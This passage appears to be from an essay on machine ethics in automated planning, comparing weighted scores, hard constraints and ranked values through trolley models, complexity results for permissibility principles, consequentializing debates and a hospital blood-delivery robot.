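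The last decision is how to convert a grade into a cost in the same units as the rest of the plan, which is a separate issue from the problems of the five-point scale itself. Suppose costs are in minutes, the side road takes 15 minutes longer than the highway, and the user gives dishonesty a grade of 3 and the fine a grade of 5. If each grade point adds 4 minutes, the lie adds 12 minutes and the fine 20, so the car takes the highway and lies. If each grade point adds 6 minutes, the lie adds 18 minutes and the fine 30, so the car takes the side road. The user's grades are the same in both cases, so the person who sets the conversion rate decides whether the car lies.

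## Whether a score can express permissibility

A planner that uses preferences scores every plan and returns the one with the best score. Many moral principles only permit some plans and forbid others, without ranking them. Checking whether a score preserves such a principle requires a definition of "permissible" that doesn't depend on the score. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives six definitions for whole plans, applies them to two versions of the trolley problem, and works out how hard it is for a computer to check a plan against each one.

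### Two trolley models

In the switch version, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a big man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him. Both actions save five people and kill one, but many people accept the first and reject the second.

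Ordinary classical planning cannot describe a tram that moves by itself, because in it only the agent's actions change the world. Lindner and colleagues therefore add events that happen at fixed times. In the switch model, the tram moves onto the track that the lever selects and kills whoever is there. In the footbridge model, pushing changes the man's state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track", and the tram kills the five people if he is still on the bridge when it arrives. The hard goal in both models is that the five are alive.

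The five people are worth 5 if they are alive at the end and −5 if they are dead, and the one man is worth 1 or −1. Actions also have utilities: −1 for pushing, which is modelled as bad in itself, and 0 for pulling. A plan's total counts only the facts in its last state, so pulling and pushing both score 5 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. Doing nothing is not strictly a plan, because it misses the hard goal, but it is the obvious alternative for comparison.

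### Six principles

In the definitions, a bad fact is a fact with negative utility, and a bad action is an action with negative utility.

- *Deontological:* the plan contains no bad action.
- *Utilitarian:* no state that the agent can reach has a higher total than the plan's last state.
- *Do-no-harm:* every bad fact that is true at the end would still be true if the agent had left out any part of the plan.
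- *Asimovian:* every bad fact that is true at the end would also be true at the end of every alternative plan.
- *Do-no-instrumental-harm:* no bad fact that is true at the end is a means to one of the goals.
- *Double effect:* the plan contains no bad action, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, no harm is a means to a goal, and the total is above zero.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing | Difficulty of checking a plan |
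|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | yes | no | yes | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do-no-harm | no | no | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | yes | no | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | yes | no | no | co-NP-complete |

Do-no-harm forbids both pulling and pushing, because the one man would have lived if the bystander had done neither. It permits doing nothing, because there is no action to leave out. The Asimovian principle, named after Asimov's law that a robot must neither injure people nor let them come to harm, also forbids doing nothing, because pulling or pushing would have saved the five, so it permits none of the options. Any plan that passes the Asimovian principle also passes do-no-harm, because the alternatives it is compared with include the same plan with some steps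 left out.

The do-no-harm definition needs the words "any part" because a test that removed one action at a time would miss some harms. Suppose a hospital robot unplugs a medicine fridge and also props its door open, and either action alone would spoil the medicine. The medicine still spoils if only one action is left out, so only leaving out both shows that the robot caused the damage. If leaving out one step makes a later step impossible, the do-no-harm test skips the later step as well.

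The do-no-harm principle differs from the constraints of Weld and Etzioni, which accept a harm already present at the start. Under do-no-harm, a robot may not repair such a harm and then bring it back, because it could have left out the second step. But it may cause a harm and repair it afterwards, unless the modeller adds a memory fact to record that the harm occurred. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* later restated the principle more simply, requiring that the plan not cause any bad fact that holds in its final state.

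To find out whether a harm is a means to a goal, Lindner and colleagues remove an effect instead of an action. In the bridge case, they imagine that the bystander pushes the man but he doesn't end up dead on the track. He is then still on the bridge and the five die, so his death was a means to saving them. In the side-track case, the five would survive even if the tram didn't kill the man, so his death is only a side effect.

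Here, too, the test has to consider combinations of actions. If a robot lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, the room stays lit when the light from either one is removed. But removing every instance of an effect can also give the wrong result. If a robot presses a light switch twice, removing one press changes whether the light ends up on, but removing both does not. The definition therefore tests whether removing the effect from *some* set of actions would make the plan miss its goal.

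The answer also depends on how the modeller divides up the facts. The footbridge model combines the man's death and his position in the single fact "dead on the track". If these were separate facts, removing only the death would leave a living man in the tram's way, and the five would still survive, so his death would no longer count as a means. Do-no-instrumental-harm would then permit the push. Double effect would still forbid it, but only because the modeller had marked pushing as bad.

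### How hard it is to check a plan

Checking the deontological principle takes one pass through the plan to look for bad actions. The time grows in proportion to the plan's length.

Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle requires searching everything else the agent could have achieved. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. They take any planning problem and add two facts worth 1 point each. The agent can make the first fact true at any time, but the second only after achieving the original goal. A plan that makes just the first fact true scores 1. It is permissible only if no plan scores 2, meaning the original problem has no solution. Checking this plan therefore settles whether the original problem can be solved. The Asimovian principle is equally hard to check, because the checker may need to run a planner for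 every bad fact in the final state.

Checking whether a plan is permissible is co-NP-complete for the other three principles. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For do-no-harm, the proof that a plan is impermissible consists of a bad fact and the steps the agent should have left out. A computer can simulate the shortened plan and check that the harm no longer occurs. There is no known short proof that a plan is permissible, because leaving out any combination of steps might have prevented the harm.

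Lindner and colleagues show that do-no-harm is among the hardest problems in co-NP by turning a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a set satisfies a list of conditions. The plan's steps make every variable true, check the conditions, remove an existing harm if they all hold, and finally bring the harm back. Omitting the last step avoids the harm only if all the conditions hold. Omitting the step for a variable leaves that variable false, so choosing which of these steps to omit amounts to choosing values for the variables. The harm is therefore avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

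### Which principles fit a weighted score

The utilitarian principle fits a score best, and Lindner and colleagues call checking it very similar to over-subscription planning. If the modeller turns the utilities into weights, sets the action costs to zero and drops the hard goals, an optimal planner will return a plan that the principle permits. The hard goals must be dropped because the principle compares a plan with every reachable state. If the goal in the footbridge model were to keep the man on the bridge, doing nothing would be the only valid plan. The planner would return it, but the principle would forbid it because the agent could have reached a state with utility 4.

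The modeller can enforce the deontological principle as a ban by deleting the bad actions from the model, so that only permissible plans remain. A score can do the same if each use of a bad action adds a penalty of 1 and the planner accepts only plans with no penalty. If the planner may trade the penalty for something else, it can accept a plan that contains a bad action, which the principle forbids.

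Under do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect, one of the two trolley plans is permissible and the other is not, but both score 4. The modeller could add the −1 for pushing, but that plan would still score 3, well above the −4 for doing nothing. For doing nothing to score higher, the penalty for pushing has to exceed 8. If there were ten people on the track, worth 10 or −10, it would have to exceed 18. Both principles forbid the push in either case, but the modeller has to work out a new penalty for each case. The penalty would also count against pushing the man off the track to save him.

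Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan can be permissible in one situation and impermissible in another, even if its actions and final state are the same. Suppose the robot unplugs the fridge to charge its battery, and the medicine spoils. This is impermissible if the medicine would have stayed usable had the robot not acted. It is permissible if the staff are going to spoil the medicine at noon anyway by switching off the fridge for cleaning, because the medicine would then spoil whichever parts of the plan were left out. In both cases the robot ends up charged and the medicine spoiled, so any fixed weights on these actions and facts give the plan the same score.

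A careful modeller could remove the penalty for spoiled medicine on Tuesday, but the important question is whether a program could make such adjustments for every planning problem.

### What the complexity result implies

Suppose a program could read any planning problem and choose, in polynomial time, weights and a threshold such that a plan satisfies do-no-harm exactly when its score reaches the threshold. Checking a plan would then be easy, because one could run the program, carry out the plan in the model, add up the weights and compare the total with the threshold. The theorem of Lindner and colleagues implies that no such program can be both fast and always right unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, though they do not draw this conclusion themselves.

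All of this takes polynomial time. But the check is co-NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in co-NP. It would also give one for every problem in NP, because each NP problem is a co-NP problem with the yes and no answers swapped. P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would then equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

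The argument applies to sums of weights and also to scores that use memory facts, penalties for each violation, preferences about the course of a plan or complicated formulas, as long as a computer can evaluate the score quickly. The same reasoning applies to the do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect principles.

The argument does not rule out finding suitable weights for one small problem, as with the penalty for pushing. It also applies only to verdicts that follow from a plan's own score. If "permissible" meant that no other plan scores higher, the checker would have to compare the plan with every other plan. That comparison is already PSPACE-complete for a sum of utilities, so it could include all the computation that do-no-harm requires.

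A planner returns only one plan, so it can return a permissible plan without classifying every plan correctly. In a problem with no hard goals, a score that rewards only inaction would always select a plan that satisfies do-no-harm, but a robot using it would be useless.

Worst-case results may also matter little for small problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cautions that polynomial time does not definitively separate what computers can do in practice from what they cannot. A method whose running time grows as n¹⁰⁰ counts as tractable, while many officially intractable problems are easy when the input is small. A plan with four steps has only 15 shortened versions, which a computer can check immediately.

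The modeller could also build the check into the planning problem. After the robot's last action, extra actions would restore the initial state, replay the plan with some steps missing and compare the harms, repeating this for each combination of missing steps. A fact would record whether any shortened plan had avoided a harm, and an ordinary soft or hard goal could refer to that fact. Klassen and colleagues use a similar device when they save a state and test what other agents can still achieve. The theorem does not rule this out, because planning is computationally hard enough to encode the check. But a plan with 20 steps has more than a million shortened versions, so the compiled plan could be millions of steps long. The weight would then work, because the rest of the model would already have determined whether the plan was permissible.

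### Comparing a plan with one alternative

Much of this difficulty comes from considering every part of a plan that the agent might have left out. A simpler definition would compare the plan only with doing nothing. The modeller could work out in advance which bad facts would come about even if the robot did nothing, and penalise only the others. The penalty for spoiled medicine would then apply on Monday but not on Tuesday. A score could reproduce the verdicts of this simpler principle exactly and quickly.

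The two definitions sometimes give different results. Suppose a patient is about to fall, and the robot catches him and then drops him. He would have fallen without the robot too, so the plan counts as harmless under the simpler test. Do-no-harm forbids the plan, because the robot could have left out the dropping.

*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) gives an example that makes the full definition look worse. A crate stands on a railway line, and a train will hit it unless somebody moves it. A second crate stands nearby, and the player must push either of them onto a target. The direct route is to push the second crate, which takes two moves to the right and a push upwards. If the player left out the first move, the remaining steps would happen to push the first crate off the line in time. Do-no-harm therefore forbids the direct route, because leaving out part of the plan would avoid the crash.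 Doing nothing would be permissible, although it leads to the same crash.

The result in this example also depended on how Benninger wrote the actions. In the original model, each move named its starting square, so leaving out the first move made the later ones impossible. The planner skipped them all, did not find the lucky variation and would have permitted the direct route. Benninger fixed this by writing moves as directions, but Fast Downward then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07 to translate the small problem.

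Philosophers often define harm by saying that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this definition into a formula for uncertain outcomes. In their example, half of all untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both lead to a survival rate of 80 per cent, because half of the patients whom the first treatment does not cure recover anyway. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 per cent of the total, would have lived without it.

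A score based only on survival cannot distinguish the treatments. The modeller could add a penalty for deaths after the second treatment, much like a penalty for pushing, but Richens and colleagues prove that such a repair cannot work in general. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the agent will choose a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as useful on average and cause less harm. Retraining the agent after the change does not help if the objective stays the same.

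Their alternative is to maximise

V = U − λh,

where U is the user's utility, h is the harm compared with a default action, and λ says how strongly the agent should avoid causing harm. With λ above zero, this objective never favours a needlessly harmful action. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

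This is still a weighted score, but one of its terms depends on what would otherwise have happened. Calculating h requires a model of causes, which learning systems often lack. A planner already has one, because its model specifies what every action does in every state. The calculation also needs a default to compare with, such as no treatment, a placebo or a doctor's usual practice, and the choice of default can change the verdict. Unlike do-no-harm, the formula permits a harm if the benefit is large enough.

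### A planner that checks for harm

Benninger also modified Fast Downward to build a planner for the full do-no-harm definition. It guides A* search by the estimated total cost plus a penalty for the number of bad facts that a partial plan has caused. The penalty only makes the planner try other plans first, because a later action might still repair the harm. When the search reaches a goal, the planner applies the full definition and rejects the plan if some shortened version avoids a harm.

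The tests used four puzzles based on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto targets. Benninger added trains that crash into crates, and cats that die if the player or a crate moves onto their square. Ordinary A* found plans of 8, 7, 5 and 5 steps, all impermissible. The modified planner found permissible plans of 10, 9, 22 and 22 steps.

The third and fourth puzzles have the same solution, but the fourth adds a train crash that nobody can prevent. The faster versions of the planner solved the third in less than a second. The fourth took more than 12 minutes, and three of the five versions did not finish within an hour. In the third puzzle, the final plan contains no bad facts, so the planner has nothing to check. In the fourth, it has to establish that none of about four million shortened plans would have prevented the crash.

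Rejecting plans was much faster. The planner first checked what would have happened if the player had done nothing, and this was usually enough to show that the player had killed the cat. In one run on the fourth puzzle, it went through 4,674 candidate plans before it accepted one.

The fastest version on the two longer puzzles used an ordinary weighted score to guide the search. The score penalised every bad fact, whoever had caused it. In the fourth puzzle the crash added the same penalty to almost every plan, so that penalty hardly affected which plan the planner tried next. The score was useful for guiding the search, but the planner still needed the full check to determine which plans were permissible.

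### Can every theory be a kind of maximising?

Some philosophers would reply that the search for weights has been too narrow. *Consequentializing moral theories* argues that one can "consequentialize" any plausible moral theory by ranking outcomes according to whatever is relevant to right and wrong under that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry gives the example of a theory under which people must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The restated theory ranks every outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above every outcome in which the agent breaks one. It then requires the agent to bring about a top-ranked outcome, so it still forbids lying and murder.

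Do-no-harm is easy to restate in this sense. A plan gets 1 point if it causes no avoidable harm and 0 if it does. As long as some available option is permissible, the options with the highest score are exactly the permissible ones. This doesn't contradict the complexity argument, because computing the score requires the same check as before. The encyclopedia describes a general procedure that builds the ranking from the original theory's verdicts. That is enough for a philosopher who wants to know whether a ranking exists, but a planner can't use the ranking until the verdicts have been computed.

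The restated theory also need not be a sum. Brown (2011) points out in *Consequentialize This* that consequentialists can judge an outcome as a whole, without adding up the values of its parts. Two things that are good separately may be bad in combination. The weights of soft goals are added up, so they miss such effects unless the modeller includes the combinations as further goals. Even a successful defence of consequentializing would therefore not show that a short list of weights can express every principle.

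The defenders have different aims. Some want a theory that keeps the appeal of maximising the good but does not require killing one innocent person to help several others. Others, such as James Dreier, think the original and restated theories are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar's aim is practical. His moral theory gives verdicts for cases in which the agent knows all the facts, and restating it as a ranking lets him use decision theory when the agent does not. Modellers who turn principles into preferences are closest to Lazar, because they also want to use an existing tool.

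Critics object that the restated theory may give the wrong explanation of why an act is wrong. It makes lying wrong because of where the outcome ranks, rather than because of God's will or respect for the person deceived. According to the encyclopedia, the method also works in reverse, since a Kantian could turn utilitarianism into a form of Kantianism by defining respect for humanity as maximising happiness. Being able to translate each theory into the other is no reason to prefer maximising.

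Philosophers also disagree about whether the method always works. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Peterson and Portmore among those who think it works for every plausible theory, and Brown among those who deny this. Brown proves that a theory can be restated as maximising a single good only if it meets three conditions.

One condition is that the theory must rank outcomes the same way for every agent. Many people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. On this view, Abe and Bert have different aims, so no single ranking fits both. This is less of a problem in classical planning, where the weights belong to one agent.

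Another condition is that at least one option must always be permissible. The Asimovian principle violates this condition because it forbids everything the bystander can do. Maximising always permits something if there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete, because at least one option must rank highest. Brown considers leaving some outcomes unranked against each other, but argues that an option is still among the best if no other option is better. A score with a threshold can express the Asimovian verdict by rejecting all the options. But the tram keeps moving, so a robot that finds no permissible plan has in effect chosen to let the five people die.

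Brown's remaining condition is that if one option is right and another is wrong, the second is wrong whenever the first is available. This excludes theories that accept anything good enough. Suppose a plan is permissible if its value is at least 80 per cent of the best available. With plans worth 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so only the plan worth 80 is impermissible. If the plan worth 120 becomes unavailable, the minimum falls to 80 and the plan worth 80 becomes permissible, even though the plan worth 100 is still available. A planner can apply this rule by finding the best value and then accepting any plan that reaches the minimum. The weights can stay the same, but somebody has to justify the 80 per cent threshold.

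## Prohibitions and strict priority between values

If the modeller makes honesty a hard goal, the car in the hospital dilemma never lies, whatever the other weights are. Suppose the modeller also makes avoiding a fine a hard goal, and roadworks then close the side road. Every remaining way to the hospital involves a lie or a fine, so the planner finds no plan and the passengers stay at home. If both were soft goals, the car would reach the hospital, but on other days it might lie when it did not need to.

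Grandi, Lorini, Parker and Alami call such a situation a moral conflict in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*. In a moral conflict, no plan of any length satisfies all of the agent's values, which may include non-moral ones such as not leaving doors open. Some conflicts depend on the initial state, like the one caused by the roadworks. Others follow from what the agent can do, whatever the initial state, and a few are purely logical, such as a demand that a door always be open and always be shut. A modeller can look for logical conflicts before anyone builds the robot, but roadworks may appear only once the robot is in use. Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, so in general it is as hard as planning.

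An agent whose values conflict could drop some of them until it can satisfy the rest together. It might keep a set to which no other value can be added, or keep as many values as possible. If a robot can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", both rules allow either choice, since each choice keeps exactly one value, so the robot also needs a ranking of the values by importance.

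### The same norm as a ban and as a cost

*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) expresses one norm both as a ban and as a cost. A robot in a simulated warehouse patrols the edge of a room divided into cells. It must visit enough of the edge cells within a fixed number of moves, and the norm is that it should not enter a cell where a person is standing. Under the ban, the A* search never considers entering such a cell, whereas under the cost, entering one adds a chosen number to the ordinary cost of the move.

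In an easy layout, where a short detour avoids everybody, the robot takes the detour if the penalty is above 4. In a harder layout, the penalty has to be above 8. A robot with a penalty of 5 therefore avoids everybody only in the easy layout. The ban makes it avoid everybody in both layouts if the patrol allows enough moves. The route that does so in the harder layout takes 30 moves, so with a limit of 29 the robot has no plan. Jones and Wray's results list it as having avoided people, with a note that it did so by not moving.

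They then added a correction to each version. When the ban leaves no plan, the robot may disturb one person, then one more if that is not enough. When the penalty for disturbing people is 4 or less and the planned route disturbs somebody, the robot plans again with a penalty of 5 and keeps the new route if it fits the limit. In the hard layout, the relaxed ban needed 3,913 decision steps to find a successful patrol, while a fixed penalty of 9 needed 14,654. Both robots disturbed people because every route that avoided this was too long.

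With the relaxed ban, the robot's first priority is to complete the patrol, its second is to disturb as few people as possible, and its third is to save moves. This order is suitable when the ban is a matter of courtesy, but a robot should not relax a ban on running people over, even by one person, to finish a patrol. Jones and Wray propose relaxing the norm where the patrol is critical and the disturbance matters less, so the designer still has to judge when that is the case.

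They also point out that a robot can measure how much a barrel slows it down, but it can't find out from anything in the warehouse how bad it is to disturb a person. They suggest that a robot that doesn't know this might treat the norm as a ban by default.

### Keeping ethics out of the score

In a more general design, the score covers only the task, and a separate test determines which behaviour is acceptable. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, write the problem as

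maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected value of the behaviour π for the task, and ρ(π) is a moral principle that is either satisfied or not. Their agents act under uncertainty, so π is a policy, which specifies an action for every state, and not a fixed sequence of actions.

The *price of morality* is the task value lost by obeying an ethical principle. For a simulated self-driving car on three trips, a ban on driving above the speed limit had a price of 14.6 to 20.1 per cent. Also banning normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic raised the price to 21.1 to 27.9 per cent. When the car had to imitate model drivers who avoided highways and crowded places, the price on one trip was 94.4 per cent. The developer can reconsider the principle after seeing this figure, but the planner must obey the principle however high the price.

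One of their principles uses weights again, but in a limited role. The car has duties to drive smoothly and carefully, each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduced the extra travel time on the first trip from 16.1 to 7.9 per cent. The planner may trade one duty against the other, but it cannot exceed the tolerance, however much time that would save. The tolerance works like the budget in over-subscription planning, except that it limits penalties for neglected duties instead of minutes.

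Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to implement the same requirement in two ways, as a separate principle and by changing the car's rewards. The car could speed in light traffic, or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once on average, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. Every policy built with the separate principle met the requirement and was the fastest that did, while most of those built by changing the rewards broke the requirement or wasted time. The separate principle also took the experts less time, 24 minutes on average against 45. The sample was small, and the task favoured the separate principle because "at most once on average" is already a tolerance. Still, the experts knew exactly what they wanted when they changed the rewards, and they mostly failed to find numbers that produced it.

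If no policy satisfies the principle, Svegliato and colleagues call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider it. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which always returns the least objectionable policy available. This difference matters most when a conflict arises and no developer is available to resolve it.

A separate test also protects only what it covers. In *Moral Rebel Agents* by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), a rescue vehicle has orders to save one assigned victim but may stop for others, and a norm forbids it to enter hazardous areas. Over 1,000 random scenarios, a vehicle that checked the hazard norm first and then maximised a rescue score never broke the norm. But it saved its assigned victim in only 50.7 per cent of the scenarios, partly because it stopped for other people. Another version, which stopped only if it could still reach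 the assigned victim in time, saved that victim in 81.1 per cent of the scenarios. It also rescued more people, an average of 1.54 instead of 1.36.

These figures come from runs in which crossing a hazard took no extra time, so a vehicle that ignored the norm and drove straight to its assigned victim always succeeded. Obeying the norm therefore meant failing about one assigned rescue in five. When hazards slowed the vehicles down, the version that protected its assigned task succeeded in 81.2 per cent of the scenarios, while the one that drove straight through succeeded in 72.6 per cent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran both conditions to separate the moral rule from its practical benefits.

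### Checkers outside the planner

The ethical tests can run on a different computer from the planner. Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, built such a system for moving personal data around a network. The planner produces plans in order of cost and sends each one to a legal checker, which rejects any plan that contains an illegal action, such as taking data out of the European Union without its owner's permission. Once the planner has collected enough legal plans, an ethical checker picks one.

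The ethical checker compares plans rather than classifying them as right or wrong. It uses six criteria in strict order: technical safety, data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory protection and data parsimony, which means using as little data as possible. A lower criterion counts only when the plans tie on all the higher ones. The designer can also give several criteria the same rank, and the checker then treats each one's ranking of the plans as a vote and combines the votes with a standard voting rule.

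In one test, the plan would send a user's processed data through a node with a high safety level. After the processing, the node's level dropped to low, and the checker switched to a route through a safer node. The planner's model of what was possible had not changed.

Separate checkers let specialists in each country maintain their own rules, but they need a lot of communication. In the simplest scenario, the modules exchanged 16,916 messages when the checkers had to request every fact from the planner, and 25 when each checker kept its own copy of the facts it used.

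A more serious weakness is that the planner decides which plans the ethical checker evaluates. In the experiments, it generated at most 16 plans and chose them by cost alone. If the safest route had the seventeenth-lowest cost, the checker could not select it, even though safety is its highest criterion. Cost therefore has a kind of priority over ethics that does not appear in the ranking. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing the candidates from several points of view, or consulting the checkers during the search.

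### How strictly people apply a rule

Everyday rules are often less strict than their wording. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. The final sample was 301 participants, who read short stories and said whether a person could go to the front. The 25 stories were set at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. One customer had dropped a spoon and needed another, one wanted to buy a second soda, and one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

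The share of participants who accepted cutting in the queue varied by degrees from story to story. If everybody had treated the rule against cutting as absolute, almost all the answers would have been "no". If everybody had allowed cutting except by people who wanted the main service, the stories would have fallen into two clear groups. This variation is evidence against using either rule as a hard constraint on a robot that shares a queue with people.

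The study by Awad and colleagues is weaker evidence that people weigh the rule against other things. Each participant could answer only "yes" or "no", so an even split might come from two groups that each apply a strict rule with different exceptions. Awad and colleagues also stress that they describe what people think is acceptable, which may differ from what is right.

Participants also rated each story on other questions, such as how much worse off the first and last people in line would be. Their verdicts were most strongly related to their ratings of how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in line. A planner's score normally covers only the effects of one agent's plan, so it omits this consideration unless the modeller adds it. Cutting in line to take a spoon might delay the queue as much as cutting in line to buy a soda, yet people may feel differently about everyone doing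 the first than about everyone doing the second.

Awad and colleagues represent such judgments by extending CP-nets, which are diagrams of conditional preferences like "red wine rather than white if there is meat". Their version adds variables for the situation and for how a person evaluates it. In their example, John never lets anybody cut in line at the airport, for security reasons, but elsewhere he lets people in unless he is late. The extended CP-net can represent a rule that is absolute in one place and flexible in another without using any numbers.

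### Ranked values and a blood-delivery robot

When values have a strict priority order, a prohibition ranked highest works like a hard constraint whenever some plan can satisfy it. In a moral conflict, the planner still returns a plan, and the ranking determines which values it gives up.

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, each value is a formula in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the whole course of a plan, as PDDL3's trajectory constraints do. The operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" can be nested, so the modeller can write "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them". The modeller groups the values into sets Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, from highest to lowest priority. To compare two plans, the planner starts with Ω₁ and moves to the next set only if the plans are equal on the current one.

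This comparison has two versions. The *counting order* ranks one plan above another if the first satisfies more values in the set, and ranks them equal if they satisfy the same number. The *qualitative order* ranks one plan above another only if the first satisfies every value in the set that the second does, and at least one more. It ranks them equal only if they satisfy the same values.

Grandi and colleagues' example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which causes a delay, or sound a loud air horn, which is annoying. Near the operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. Either action clears the way, and the robot can then move to its destination. This is how the two plans compare when the robot is far from the theatre:

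| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never do anything dangerous | yes | yes |
| Never annoy anyone | yes | no |
| Reach the destination | yes | yes |
| Reach it without delay | no | yes |

Avoiding danger has the highest priority, followed by avoiding annoyance. The last two rows are the robot's own goals, and a number called the *degree of morality* sets their place in the ranking. At degree 3, they come last. The plans are equal on danger, but asking causes less annoyance, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the hospital can lower the degree to 2, which ranks the goals above avoiding annoyance but below avoiding danger. The robot then sounds the horn, because that plan achieves both goals and asking achieves only one.

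If the same urgent delivery takes the robot past the operating theatre, the robot asks instead of sounding its horn, because the horn would now violate the highest value. At degree 1, its goals would come before everything else, so it would sound the horn even there. Grandi and colleagues therefore restrict this robot to degrees 2 and 3.

Comparing two plans in this way takes polynomial time. The computer runs both plans in the model, checks each value against the resulting states, and goes down the ranking until the plans differ. The deciding set also provides a short explanation, such as "the robot asked because the horn would have annoyed somebody". Deciding whether a better plan of a given length exists is PSPACE-complete, so ranking the values leaves planning in the same complexity class.

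Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster proposed a related method in 2016 which, as Kolker and colleagues describe it, derives an order over plans from a ranking of ethical principles. It compares plans by their worst violations, so a plan that annoys ten people ranks above one that endangers a patient. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* notes that the method's principles use propositional logic, which has no operators for time.

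Grandi and colleagues have since applied ranked formulas to settings with several agents. In such settings, a robot may not know, for example, whether a person will step aside when asked. According to Kolker and colleagues, the later method handles this uncertainty without probabilities, by judging plans optimistically, pessimistically or by how well they avoid blame.

### Imitating priority with large weights

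A modeller who wants strict priority does not always need a new planner. For the counting order, suitable weights give the same result. Each weight must be larger than all the lower-priority weights put together, plus the largest cost that could count against the higher-priority plan. If level k has nₖ values with a weight of wₖ each, the condition is

wₖ > Σ nⱼwⱼ + C,

where the sum covers all the levels j below k, and C is that largest cost. A plan that satisfies one more value at level k then wins even if it loses everything below.

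With no action costs, C is 0. When the blood robot's goals come last, they can have a weight of 1 each. Avoiding annoyance then needs a weight above 2, so the smallest whole number is 3, and avoiding danger needs a weight above 5, so the smallest is 6. When the goals come second, avoiding annoyance can have a weight of 1, the goals 2 each, and avoiding danger 6 again.

| Ranking | Weights (danger, annoyance, two goals) | Ask | Horn | Horn near the theatre |
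|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals last | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Goals second | 6, 1, 2, 2 | 9 | 10 | 4 |

Asking scores the same near the theatre as elsewhere, so every choice matches the ranking. An ordinary planner that handles action costs could find these plans with the compilations described earlier.

Action costs raise the minimum weights needed. If C were 2, the weights for the first ranking would have to be at least 18, 9, 3 and 3. Under a fixed budget, the original weights could stay the same.

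The weights also grow quickly with the number of values. With five levels of 50 values each and no action costs, they would be 1, 51, 2,601, 132,651 and 6,765,201. An exact planner can handle such numbers, but many planners return a plan whose cost is only close to the minimum. If every plan violates one value at the top level, a planner that accepts costs within 1 per cent of the minimum could return a plan with 26 avoidable violations at the middle level.

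A fixed weight can guarantee priority only if there is a limit on the total penalty for lower-priority violations. Suppose that the robot cannot ask people to move, and that the modeller sets a penalty of 3 points for every use of the horn instead of once for the whole plan. A route past the operating theatre needs one blast and has a total penalty of 9 points, 6 of them for the danger. A safer route has four people in the way and a total penalty of 12, so the robot takes the dangerous one. Raising the penalty for danger to 100 makes the robot choose the safer route only if fewer than 35 people are in the way.

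Adding goals later causes a similar failure. Suppose the hospital gives the robot three new errands, each with a weight of 1, that it can complete only if it arrives without delay. Although these errands are ranked last, they raise the horn plan from 8 points to 11, while asking stays at 10. The robot starts sounding its horn in the corridors, even though nobody has changed the weight for annoyance. With a strict ranking, the person who adds the errands only has to place them at the lowest level.

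No set of weights can reproduce the qualitative order, because that order leaves some plans unranked. Suppose honesty, punctuality and privacy all belong to one set. Plan A is honest and punctual, plan B is only honest, and plan C respects only privacy. A is better than B, but C is unranked against both. A must score higher than B, so C cannot tie with both. C must therefore score above B, below A, or both, although the modeller specified neither ranking.

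If the qualitative order leaves two plans unranked on one set, it also ignores the sets below it. The counting order would instead treat B and C as tied, with one value each, and use a lower value such as tidiness to choose between them. Weights that meet the condition above still lead to a plan that no other plan beats in the qualitative order. But they don't show that there were other such plans, or that the choice between them depended on the numbers.

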